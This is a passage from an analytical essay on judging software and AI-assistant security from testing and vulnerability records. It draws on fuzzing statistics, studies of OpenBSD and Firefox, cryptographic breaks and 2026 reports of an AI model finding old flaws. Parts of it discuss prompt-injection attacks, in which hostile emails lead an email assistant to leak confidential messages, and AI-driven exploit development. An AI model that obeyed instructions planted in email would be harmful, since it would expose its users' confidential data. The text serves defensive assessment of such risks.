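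Jonsson and Olovsson hypothesized that an attack has three phases. During the learning phase, attackers seldom succeed, presumably because they don't yet know enough. They succeed much more often during the standard attack phase. Success becomes rare again in the innovative attack phase, when they have to devise their own methods. In the standard phase, the breaches were statistically equivalent and the times between them followed an exponential distribution, so Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that ordinary reliability methods might apply there.

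This supports the exponential curve for one part of an attack on one kind of target. The students breached their system often enough for the researchers to fit a distribution, whereas the buyer of an email assistant hopes that testers will find nothing. A low success rate in the innovative phase is also less reassuring than it looks, because once someone publishes a new method, everyone else can use it as a standard one, and a system that had withstood the old methods becomes easy to breach again.

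### A million flaws and one attacker

A defender has to remove every flaw an attacker might find, because the attacker needs only one. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson illustrated this imbalance with numbers. He imagined that a large product such as Windows 2000 had a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army, wants a list of informers from a British Army computer, and can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for bugs. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments.

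In a year Paddy can expect to find

1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug.

If Brian has the benefit of *T* hours of testing, the probability that he has found the same bug is

1 − exp(−*T*/10⁹).

After 100 million hours of testing, Brian has a 9.5% chance of having found Paddy's bug. (Anderson's paper gives Brian 10 million hours, but its other figures, 100,000 bugs found and a 10% chance of finding Paddy's, require 100 million.) Brian has probably still missed that bug, despite doing 100,000 times as much testing as Paddy.

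The result depends heavily on *T*. The table assumes that Brian repairs everything he finds and adds no new bugs.

| Brian's testing, in hours | Chance he has found Paddy's bug | Bugs left | Hours Paddy needs to find one of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 9.5% | 905,000 | 1,100 |
| 1 billion | 63% | 368,000 | 2,700 |
| 3 billion | 95% | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 billion | 99.995% | 45 | 22 million |

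Paddy loses his advantage once Brian has tested for several times the average time it takes to find a given bug. Testing Windows 2000 that much by hand would be hopeless, because three billion hours is about 1.7 million working years.

A small component might have ten bugs, each taking 10,000 hours to find on average. Paddy's first 1,000 hours yield one bug, as they did with Windows. But if Brian tests for 100,000 hours, or about 55 working years, the chance that any of the ten remains is about 1 in 2,200. A buyer who knows only that testers found one bug in their first 1,000 hours cannot tell whether the system is like Windows or like the small component.

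Anderson recognised this solution, but he doubted that suppliers would adopt it, because a small security-critical core makes work harder for the developers whose applications they want to attract. He also noted that one repair can remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler prevents a whole class of memory errors. This matters for the email assistant, because nobody can list all the hostile wordings that might work on it. Blocking them one at a time would leave the company in Brian's position with Windows, but requiring a person to approve every message to an outsider would stop many of them at once.

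Anderson's assumption that all bugs are equally hard to find favours Paddy. Suppose instead there are 990 easy bugs, which take a million hours each to find on average, and 10,000 hard ones, which take a billion. Paddy still expects to find one bug in 1,000 hours of work, but 99 times out of 100 it will be an easy one. Brian will have found almost all the easy bugs in his 100 million hours, so there is now a 99% chance that he already knows about Paddy's. About 9,000 hard bugs remain, and finding one of them would take Paddy about 110,000 hours, which is a year's work for sixty people. The asymmetry therefore no longer helps a lone attacker, but it still helps a government that can assign that many people.

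A defender can work out the worst case without knowing how difficulty varies between bugs. If a bug takes *M* hours to find on average, it survives *T* hours of testing with probability exp(−*T*/*M*), and an attacker then finds it at a rate of 1/*M* per hour. Multiplying this probability by this rate gives the largest result when *M* equals *T*, because testing has probably removed the easier bugs and attackers rarely find the harder ones. With *N* bugs at the start, attackers therefore find the survivors at a rate of at most about *N*/(2.72 × *T*) per hour. For ten bugs and 100,000 hours of testing, that is at most about one bug every 27,000 hours.

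This bound, like the table, assumes that attackers search the same way testers do. A bug that would take Brian a billion hours to find may take Paddy a week if he has a technique Brian lacks.

### Estimating what tests have missed

Nobody knows how many flaws a real product has, so nobody can put true values into Anderson's formula. Ecologists face a similar problem when they have trapped insects for a month and want to estimate the chance that the next one belongs to a species they haven't caught yet. Marcel Böhme applied their statistical methods to software testing in *STADS* (2018).

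His main application was *fuzzing*, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each input corresponds to a trapped insect, and each distinct way the program behaves, such as a path through its code, corresponds to a species. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input will reveal something new is

(number of behaviours seen exactly once) / (number of inputs tried).

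Suppose a tester sends the email assistant 1,000 generated emails and sorts its responses into kinds, such as summarising, drafting a reply, searching the files or asking the user a question. If four kinds of response occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next email produces a new kind is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. This is because, if one of the 1,000 emails is removed at random, the chance that none of the other 999 produced its kind of response is 4 in 1,000, and a new email is in almost the same position as the one removed.

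If none of the 1,000 emails caused a leak, a leak would be a new kind of response, so by the Good–Turing estimate its probability on the next email should be no more than about 0.4%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) sets out this upper bound for any test campaign that has exposed no error. The rule of three gives a similar figure, 0.3%, but that figure would be the same whether the assistant had responded in ten ways or in 500. The Good–Turing estimate rises when tests keep turning up new behaviour, a sign that much of the system is still unexplored.

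In one fuzzing campaign in *STADS*, the estimated chance that an input would reveal a new behaviour fell from 7 in a million after twelve hours to 0.8 in a million after twenty-four. A tester can use such figures to decide when to stop, but has to account for the speed of testing. At 1,000 inputs a second, even the lower figure means a new behaviour about every 21 minutes.

To apply the method to an AI assistant, a person has to decide what counts as a new kind of reply. Program code doesn't require this decision, because a tool can record which path each input took and the paths serve as categories. If "drafts a polite answer" is a single category, an answer that quotes a confidential contract may fall into it unnoticed, and the bound fails. The estimate also applies only to the next input from the same source, so an estimate based on generated emails doesn't cover emails written by a human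 attacker.

### What the next flaw costs

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how the effort needed to find new flaws rises. They ran two widely used fuzzing tools on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. To estimate what more machines would have achieved, they assumed that if a tool found a flaw after 64 minutes, 64 machines would have found it after one. This leaves out the overhead of coordinating machines, so the real returns would be lower.

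On a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would have needed less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Finding additional vulnerabilities in the same time required exponentially more machines, because each doubling added about the same number of new ones. A straight line fitted to the number of vulnerabilities found against the logarithm of the number of machines explained at least 97% of the variation.

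Böhme and Falk illustrate this with Google, which was fuzzing software on more than 25,000 machines. In their hypothetical, the company has stopped finding bugs, moves to 2.5 million machines for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker with the same tools would then need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

Böhme and Falk attribute the pattern to a power law, in which a few flaws are very easy to hit and a great many are hit extremely rarely. The pattern would not hold if all flaws were equally likely to be hit, or if only one remained. Anderson's example of a million equally hard bugs is therefore an exception. Their evidence suggests that a defender who searches thoroughly and fixes the flaws found can make the next one take much more effort to find for anyone who uses the same method.

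That protection depends on repairing flaws. A frozen system keeps the flaws that can already be found, and anyone who doubles their computing power finds them in half the time. The protection also depends on the attacker's search method. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about the results, Cornelius Aschermann replied that better ways of generating inputs and using feedback can reduce the effort of finding a flaw by orders of magnitude. A margin of a hundred times the defender's computing power could disappear as soon as an attacker acquired a better tool.

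Their preliminary trials also bear on whether attackers' efforts can be added up. The trials measured how much of a program's code the tools reached, which is only a rough guide to the flaws they would find. Thirty-two copies of a tool that learns from its own discoveries reached far more code when they shared those discoveries than when each worked alone. Without sharing, they did little better than 32 copies of a tool that learns nothing. If human attackers are similar, 1,000 hours of work by strangers are less dangerous than 1,000 hours by a group that shares its findings.

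### Claims that an attack can refute

All these measures describe what has happened under a certain amount of attack. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation of this kind can show a system to be secure. One successful attack proves the assistant insecure, but even after a century without one, it may still have a flaw that nobody has found. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this did not refute the view that such passwords are insecure, because a break-in could still have happened later.

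Herley is mainly concerned with the effect on security advice. If nobody can observe that a system is secure, nobody can find a secure system that lacks a recommended safeguard, so no evidence can show that the safeguard is unnecessary. The list of recommended measures therefore grows as new attacks appear, and never shrinks. His example is the rule that every account needs its own strong password. A person with 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is like learning pi to 1,362 places.

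The same could happen with the email assistant. After each reported attack, the supplier adds another filter. If no leak follows, the filter may have worked or been useless, and few managers would risk removing it to find out.

Herley applies his argument only to predictions without a time limit. "This password will be guessed" can never turn out false unless it is given a deadline, such as "by Friday". He also accepts that a claim about a safeguard becomes testable when someone specifies the conditions under which the safeguard should make a visible difference. Those conditions have to be definite. If they refer to "a sufficiently motivated attacker", the supplier can explain away any result by saying that the attacker was too motivated or not motivated enough.

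A security claim can meet this standard if it specifies a threat model and a limit on the attacker's effort. A supplier might claim that an outsider who knows how the assistant works, but can only send it email and spends no more than 500 hours, will not obtain a confidential message. Testers can then try to obtain one, and a single success within those limits refutes the claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends developing security claims through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories should develop and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems did. A company could also use such tests to decide which safeguards to remove. If several teams take as long to breach the assistant without a certain filter as with it, the company has some reason to drop the filter.

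Surviving such a test doesn't prove the claim, but it lets an assessor estimate the probability that the claim is true. If every hour of attack is equally dangerous and the assessor again starts with a flat prior, the formula for clean years also works for hours of attack. A system that has withstood *e*₀ hours has a probability of *e*₀/(*e*₀ + *e*) of withstanding *e* more. After one failed campaign of 500 hours, the system therefore has a 50% chance of withstanding another of the same length. Reaching 95% confidence would take 9,500 hours of failed attacks, which is about five years' work for one person or three months' for a team of twenty. That is far more practical than waiting for the 95 clean years needed for the same confidence in five more. The testers would have to be as skilled as the attackers in the threat model and keep trying new attacks, since repeating the same failed emails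 adds no evidence.

To apply this to five years, the company must estimate how much effort attackers will spend. If outsiders spend 100 hours a year attacking the assistant, the total is 500 hours and the 95% probability applies. If the product becomes popular and outsiders spend 10,000 hours a year on attacks that would work on any customer, the total is 50,000 hours and the probability falls to 16%.

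An hour of attack may also achieve more in later years, for instance because AI speeds up the search for flaws. If outsiders spend 100 hours a year on attacks and their productivity doubles every year, their five years of work equal 3,100 hours at the first year's rate. The probability of no leak is then 75%, even though the assistant has not changed. The supplier could repeat the test each year with the newest tools, but for a frozen assistant this would only show how much margin remained.

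## How the security of conventional software has changed with age

AI assistants have been in use for only a few years, but public records of vulnerabilities in conventional software go back decades. These records suggest that code becomes more secure with age if people keep fixing its flaws and otherwise leave it unchanged. But this takes years, and most products also gain new code, which brings new flaws.

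### Whether old code runs out of flaws

In Anderson's Windows example, a defender who had fixed 95,000 of a million bugs was barely safer than before. A real product would be in that position if researchers kept finding flaws in an old release as fast as they did when it was new. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for signs that the rate of discovery falls as a release ages.

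Rescorla took vulnerability reports up to May 2003 from ICAT, a US government index, for four operating system releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each had between 39 and 111 reported vulnerabilities. If a release was running out of flaws, the number found per quarter should have fallen as it aged. Rescorla fitted straight lines and exponential curves to the counts, and neither showed a statistically significant fall for any of the four. He also grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

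Rescorla concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is a weaker claim than saying the rate was constant. For Solaris, the rate fell by 63% over about twelve years in the best-fitting curve, but the standard error on that period was nearly nine years, so the data fit a slow decline about as well as no decline. When he pooled all the flaws, he got a half-life of about two and a half years, but he warned that this method would exaggerate any decline.

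Two years later, *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, gave a clearer answer by tracing flaws through source code. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. If even this system showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They followed it from version 2.3, released in May 1998, through seven and a half years and fifteen versions. For each of 140 reported vulnerabilities, they searched the archive of past code to find when the flaw first appeared.

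Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) had been in the code since the first version, and at least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since then. People reported 58 of these original flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. According to a reliability model fitted to the reports, the expected rate fell from one every 20 days at the beginning to one every 42 days at the end. The model also estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found, which would leave about 40 in the code after seven and a half years of work by a team known for its attention to security.

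The decline was also slow to appear. Half of the original flaws reported during the study took more than 2.6 years to surface, and the true median must be higher because this figure excludes flaws still hidden in 2005. The fall in reports became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Two of Rescorla's four releases were at most slightly over three years old when his data ended, so he could hardly have detected a similar decline in them.

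Ozment and Schechter also criticised the ICAT index for making some flaws look newer than they were. These errors probably don't explain the disagreement, because Rescorla reckoned they would have made a decline look stronger, and he still didn't find one.

Neither study measured how much effort people put into finding flaws. Vulnerability reports don't record how many people examined the software or for how long, as Ozment and Schechter acknowledged. Reports on OpenBSD's original code may have halved because flaws had become scarce, or because researchers had moved on to something else. Both studies counted flaws per year, but a buyer would rather know how many are found per thousand hours of skilled effort.

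### New code and new flaws

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, asked the same question about a longer period and a second product. They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in the Firefox web browser from 2011 to 2020. For each release, they calculated the number of vulnerabilities per million lines in code inherited from the previous release and in new code. The density fell almost continuously in inherited code but fluctuated without a steady trend in new code. They concluded that both products had become more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

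Some of the fall arises because people have had less time to find flaws in newer releases. Researchers can count only the flaws that people have found, and people had 22 years to find those in OpenBSD 2.3 but only months for those in the newest release. Suppose people take four years on average to find a flaw and are equally likely to find it at any time. They would then find about 22% of a release's flaws within one year and 92% within ten, so an old release would appear to have four times as many flaws as an equally bad new one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the last few releases. It distorts the two decades of OpenBSD data less than the nine years of Firefox data, so the OpenBSD result is stronger.

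A comparison of Firefox and OpenBSD suggests that speed of repair is a poor way to judge security. In the first nine years of each product, a vulnerability lasted 549 days on average in Firefox and 1,227 days in OpenBSD. Yet for most of that time, Firefox had nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code. More people search for flaws in a popular browser, so flaws are found sooner and more of them are counted. A supplier's claim to repair the email assistant quickly is therefore little evidence of how many flaws remain.

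Figures for a whole collection of software look worse. In *M-STAR*, Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues (2018) counted 10,747 vulnerabilities reported between 2001 and 2016 in Debian, a version of Linux that comes with thousands of optional programs, called packages. The yearly total rose as the collection grew from 8,500 packages in 2002 to 36,000 in 2013, but the number per affected package rose too, so growth alone cannot explain the increase. They compared the search for vulnerabilities to scratching at the tip of an iceberg, and saw no progress.

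Debian's rising count is compatible with OpenBSD's falling one. Ozment and Schechter tracked only the flaws that were in OpenBSD's code on one day in 1998, whereas the Debian figures include flaws in everything developers have added since. Debian's count may also have risen because more people are looking for flaws. A company that buys the email assistant uses the whole product, including its updates, so its experience may be closer to Debian's.

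### How long a flaw lasts

Another large study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), measured how long individual flaws lasted, using 5,914 vulnerabilities from eleven open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Chromium and the encryption library OpenSSL. It defined a vulnerability's lifetime as the time between the code change that introduced it and the one that repaired it.

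The date a flaw was repaired is on record, but the date it was introduced usually isn't. It can be estimated by finding when each line affected by the repair was last changed, and taking a weighted average of those dates. For a single flaw, the estimate can be wrong by years. In a test on 1,171 flaws whose history was known, the errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, but most of them cancelled out, and the estimated average lifetime was only 117 days too high. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, had used the most recent date instead, which made the average 347 days too low on the same test.

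The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or just over four years. It ranged from about two years in Chromium to nearly nine in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The lifetimes followed an exponential curve closely up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data. On such a curve, a flaw's age does not affect its chance of coming to light. With a mean of four years, the share of flaws still present after *t* years is e^(−*t*/4), so after ten years it is

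e^(−10/4) ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. The measured lifetimes agree fairly well with this, since a tenth of the flaws had lasted longer than 3,520 days, or 9.6 years. Over the five years that matter for the email assistant, the same formula leaves 29% of the flaws in place.

The differences between projects are large enough to change a buyer's conclusion. This table applies the exponential curve to the three projects with the most data:

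| Project | Average life of a flaw | Still there after 5 years | Still there after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 years | 9% | 1% |
| Firefox | 3.7 years | 26% | 7% |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 35% | 12% |

All these percentages are lower bounds, because they count only flaws that somebody eventually found and repaired. Suppose a release has 150 flaws, of which people will one day find 100. After ten years, about 8 of those 100 are still there, and so are the 50 that nobody will ever report. The real share remaining is then 58 out of 150, or 39%. Without a mathematical proof that a certain kind of flaw is absent, nobody can say whether the number of unreported flaws is 50, zero or 5,000. Neither study of OpenBSD included the 27-year-old vulnerability recently found in it, because nobody knew about it at the time.

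Undiscovered flaws may also explain why the curve is exponential. Böhme and Falk's fuzzing experiments suggested that a few flaws are very easy to find and a great many are extremely hard. If people had already found flaws of every difficulty, the hard ones should have given the curve a long tail of very old flaws. But the data can't include flaws that nobody has found, and no flaw can be older than its project. The four-year average therefore describes flaws that the search methods of the time could find, and a better method could expose others.

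The average age of flaws at repair rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them than that they were adding fewer and working through a backlog of old ones. A shrinking backlog should have changed the shape of the age distribution, which remained exponential. More encouragingly, flaws were younger on average than the code around them, and in some projects, such as Chromium, the gap was widening. This could mean that the oldest code is slowly becoming free of flaws, although the researchers could not rule out that people search it less.

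Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested whether fuzzing had reduced how long flaws went unrepaired. Open-source projects began to use modern fuzzers widely around 2016, and these tools are particularly good at exposing errors in how a program handles memory. The researchers expected the average age of repaired memory flaws to rise at first, as the tools found old ones, and then to fall well below its earlier level. They saw neither change in the Linux kernel, where the average age of memory flaws followed much the same trend as that of all other flaws.

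This does not show that fuzzing is useless, because the study included only flaws with an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Syzkaller, a fuzzer for the Linux kernel, had led to more than 3,000 repairs, most of them without an entry. The tools also kept improving. One researcher used syzkaller to report a batch of flaws in the kernel's USB drivers in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different tool then found more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively. A supplier's claim to have fuzzed its product is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier names the tool and the year.

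### Secret flaws and failed repairs

Public archives show when a flaw was repaired, but an attacker may have known about it for years by then. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, analyzed data on more than 200 zero-days for which a private research group had working attacks. On average, a flaw became public 6.9 years after the group discovered it. A quarter of the flaws became public in less than about a year and a half, and another quarter took more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of a given stock of zero-days within a year.

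All of these flaws came from one group, which had reasons to choose ones that would last, so flaws collected by criminals may not last as long. Still, the low rate of rediscovery supports one part of Rescorla's argument, that if a product has a great many flaws, the one a defender repairs is seldom the one an attacker would have used. An attacker who has a secret way into the email assistant on the first day of a five-year contract may well still have it on the last, even if the supplier repairs dozens of other flaws.

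Repairs sometimes fail as well. Li and Paxson examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. About 7% of the fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability, and nearly 5% caused another problem in the software. Incomplete fixes are dangerous because a published repair shows attackers where to look. Still, more than nine in ten fixes removed the flaw they targeted, and the steady improvement of old code depends on that success rate.

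### What attackers know about a new release

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, a 2010 study by Clark, Frei and colleagues, found that in 62% of software releases, the first reported vulnerability took longer to appear after release than the second took to follow the first. The study covered exploitable vulnerabilities in 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. It called the initial grace period the *honeymoon*. The median honeymoon lasted 110 days, and in the median release, the wait for the first vulnerability was about one and a half times as long as the wait between the first and second. If the number of flaws alone set the pace of discovery, people would probably find them fastest just after a release, while the easy ones are still there.

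If a discovery were equally likely on any day, each of the two intervals would be longer in about half of all releases. If people found the easy flaws first, the initial interval would be longer in fewer than half. It was longer in 62%, so something seems to make discovery easier after release. Clark and colleagues argue that attackers need time to become familiar with a product, as in Jonsson and Olovsson's learning phase. Releases that reused old code had shorter honeymoons than those built on new code, although programmers tend to regard code that has been in use for a long time as safer. Access to source code seems to have mattered less. The median honeymoon was 115 days for open-source releases and 98 days for closed-source ones.

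The delay may also arise because a new release has few users at first, so attackers have less to gain and fewer people are in a position to notice a flaw. The 700 releases amount to far fewer than 700 independent observations, because successive versions of a product share much of their code and one discovery can end several honeymoons at once. Clark and colleagues concluded that, in the first phase of a product's life, outside factors such as familiarity affect the rate of discovery much more than the quality of the software does. This is consistent with the decline in OpenBSD, since attackers may learn a product in months while repairs take years to add up.

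The honeymoon makes a short trial of the email assistant less informative than it looks. More than half of these releases went their first three months without a reported exploitable flaw, though nearly all of them presumably had some, so a buyer should expect a clean three-month pilot even from ordinary, flawed software.

### Whether a model's flaws can be removed one by one

Old code improves for three reasons. Each flaw is in a specific place in the program. Repairing the code there usually blocks every attack that relied on the flaw. The repair also leaves nearly all the other lines unchanged, so years of use and testing still count as evidence about them.

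Part of the email assistant is ordinary software that retrieves the messages, checks who may read them and restricts the web addresses the assistant can contact. Engineers can repair this code one flaw at a time, as Salesforce did when it tightened enforcement of its list of trusted domains. If the supplier keeps the code when it changes the model, the code could mature as OpenBSD's did.

The model itself does not have any of these properties to the same degree. Training sets its billions of numbers together, and the same numbers contribute to many different answers. A provider can train the model to ignore a particular hostile email, but there is no line of code it can remove to guarantee that a reworded version will fail. The training also changes numbers that the model uses for harmless requests.

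It is unclear how to count a model's flaws. If every email that gets the assistant to obey it is a separate flaw, there are more than anyone could list, and repairing a thousand might make no difference, whereas the general tendency to obey instructions found in email would count as only one. Providers can evidently weaken that tendency, since the 500 emails written after the LLMail-Inject contest worked much less often on GPT-5.2 than on GPT-5.4-mini, but a single successful email is enough to cause a leak. A four-year average life has no clear meaning for this kind of weakness, because it may become rarer without anyone removing it on a particular date.

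Replacing the model also interrupts its security record. Ozment and Schechter found that 61% of the lines in OpenBSD had not changed in seven and a half years, but a newly trained model may share no weights with the one before it. The nearest equivalent in conventional software is a release made entirely of new code, and Shi and colleagues found no dependable improvement in new code. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI providers, who can train each model on the attacks that defeated the last one. But attackers can also reuse what they have learned. Conventional releases built on new code had a longer honeymoon because attackers had to learn the code afresh, whereas the 500 emails came from techniques that had worked on older models, and some of them succeeded on new ones straight away.

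Keeping the same model for five years would preserve the record, but it would give attackers five years to learn a system whose model nobody repairs. A supplier that retrains the model can still offer evidence of progress, though the number of attacks it has fixed is a poor measure. A more useful measure would be how often newly written emails succeed using the techniques of attacks the supplier claims to have fixed, and whether that rate stays low when the model changes.

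## What happened to old systems when attack methods improved

A clean security record is weak evidence if the attacks were weak. Attack methods usually improve gradually, but sometimes they improve suddenly, and a system that has not changed then faces a much stronger search for flaws than it did the year before. Such a jump is a natural experiment, since it allows a before-and-after comparison that nobody arranged for research. Cryptography has had several of these jumps, and in 2026 AI models that search program code for flaws caused another.

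### Encryption methods with an expiry date

Unusually, cryptographers attach dates to their security claims. They rate a method by how many steps the best known attack needs, so breaking a method with 112 bits of security takes about 2^112 steps. NIST, the US standards institute, accepts that level until the end of 2030 and asks for 128 bits afterwards. These dates allow for faster computers but cannot account for attacks that nobody has thought of.

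MD5 and SHA-1 are *hash functions*, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a *collision*. A digital signature covers only the fingerprint, so an attacker who can make a harmless file and a harmful file that collide can get the harmless file signed and attach the signature to the harmful one. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^64 attempts for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1.

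Ronald Rivest designed the hash function MD5 in 1991. Hans Dobbertin found collisions in its central component in 1996, and Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found them in the complete function in 2004. Four years later, another team used collisions to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust. In 2012 researchers discovered that a spying program called Flame had been disguised as a Microsoft update using a collision. This was possible because Microsoft still relied on MD5 in some places sixteen years after Dobbertin's result.

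The security of SHA-1, published in 1995, also declined in stages. In 2005 Wang, Yin and Yu described a collision attack that needed 2^69 steps, about 2,000 times fewer than trial and error but still too many for anyone to carry out. NIST told US agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for signatures after 2010. Researchers at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first actual collision in 2017, about six years after agencies that met the deadline had stopped using SHA-1 for signatures.

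SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key that was meant to withstand future quantum computers, was broken with little warning in 2022. It grew out of a scheme that Jao and De Feo published in 2011. In July 2022, NIST kept SIKE in its competition for new standards as a candidate for further study. Later that month, Castryck and Decru posted an attack that recovered a key from SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Some cryptographers had already shown that the extra information SIKE's users exchanged could help to break unusual variants, but nobody had a practical attack on SIKE itself.

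After eleven years, the flat-prior formula for clean years would have given the scheme a 69% chance of lasting another five. Researchers had studied it for a decade without applying Kani's theorem, and no amount of further work with the older techniques would have exposed the flaw. These three methods are well known because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often methods fail. SHA-2, which NIST published in 2001, remains unbroken.

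A broken encryption method also endangers old messages. An outsider who copies the company's encrypted mail in the first year can try to decrypt it in the fifth, using whatever attacks exist by then. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, they combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both to read the traffic.

### A new way of searching old code

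In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that a new language model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, even though this software was well tested (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Many of the vulnerabilities were ten or twenty years old. The researchers put the model on an isolated machine with a program's source code and gave it an instruction that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability". The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain one. Separate copies of the model then took different files, read the code, ran the program to check suspected vulnerabilities and wrote reports. A final copy filtered out trivial findings.

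The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD, whose original code had needed years of repair before its rate of reported flaws fell. Computers send long messages over the internet in numbered pieces, and the receiver can report which ranges have arrived so that the sender repeats only the missing pieces. OpenBSD gained this feature in 1998, but its code checked only that the end of a reported range made sense, not the beginning. An absurd starting number made two tests that should have excluded each other both come out true. The system then tried to use a memory location that did not exist, so anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it.

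Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times for a total of less than $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The others produced several dozen more findings, none as serious. The flaw lets an attacker crash a machine, but not necessarily read anything on it. In FreeBSD, a related system, the same model developed an attack that gave an outsider full control. Carlini and colleagues don't say whether they searched both systems equally hard, but OpenBSD's long record of careful maintenance seems to have given it some protection even against a new kind of search.

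A second example shows that millions of clean tests can miss a flaw that an attacker could trigger. FFmpeg is a free program that many video services use, and researchers have fuzzed it heavily. It numbers the sections of each video frame and reserves 65,535 to mean "no section". Ordinary frames have only a handful of sections, but an attacker can build one with enough to reach the reserved number, which makes the program write data where it shouldn't. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. If those runs had been independent trials of ordinary video, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in a million. That may well be the right rate for ordinary video, but it gives no protection against someone who deliberately builds a frame that fails. The flaw had been there for sixteen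 years. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

The improvement was also abrupt. Anthropic had given its Opus 4.6 model a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. The target was a test version of Firefox without some of the browser's usual defences, so the figures overstate the danger to real users. They still suggest that attacks Opus 4.6 rarely managed became routine for Mythos Preview.

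### Which findings outsiders have confirmed

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which developed the model and had an interest in showing that it was powerful. The company hired security contractors to check reports before sending them on. In 89% of 198 reports, the contractors gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model did, and in 98% they were within one level. If the other findings are as good, Carlini and colleagues write, there are over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. But the contractors worked for Anthropic, and the reports they saw had already passed an automatic filter.

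Anthropic published hashes of documents about the findings it could not yet reveal, using a newer hash function than the two that were broken. When it releases a document, anyone can check that the document's hash matches the published one, which shows that Anthropic had the document in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the hash proves nothing about what the document contains.

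The software's maintainers are better placed to check reported bugs, because they must decide whether to change their code. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed all 112 bugs that Anthropic had found with Opus 4.6 and reported to it. These were memory errors, which a tool can verify automatically. By version 148, Mozilla had fixed the flaws used in the Firefox experiment. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, found that by mid-May Mozilla's published vulnerabilities were up 156.9% for the year and those in Google's Chrome were up 563.2%. A rise in published flaws can mean that a browser is becoming safer, if each flaw is published with a fix.

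Another maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, was less impressed. He leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and received five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos Preview. AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026), a summary of Garrity's analysis, reports that only one held up well enough to earn a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Five reports are too few to give an error rate, but they show that a finding the model's developer counts as confirmed may fail an outside check.

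The totals need similar caution. Anthropic's public ledger, launched in May, gave a total of 23,019 findings. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) traced only 126 of them to published CVEs, or about one in 180. It also found that the ledger had never grown beyond its original 1,611 detailed entries, although more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline. VulnCheck concluded that AI-assisted discovery was overhyped. Possible causes of the gap include false findings, flaws fixed without a CVE, and real flaws not yet fixed. A buyer would want to know how many findings fall into each group, because only the unfixed flaws are dangerous.

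### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws that let an outsider run code on a web server without a password. Almost every version since PHP 5.4, released in 2012, had at least one of them, according to OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026). When PHP runs out of memory during a request, it can leave half-finished data behind and may later treat it as complete. An attacker who controls that data can take over the server.

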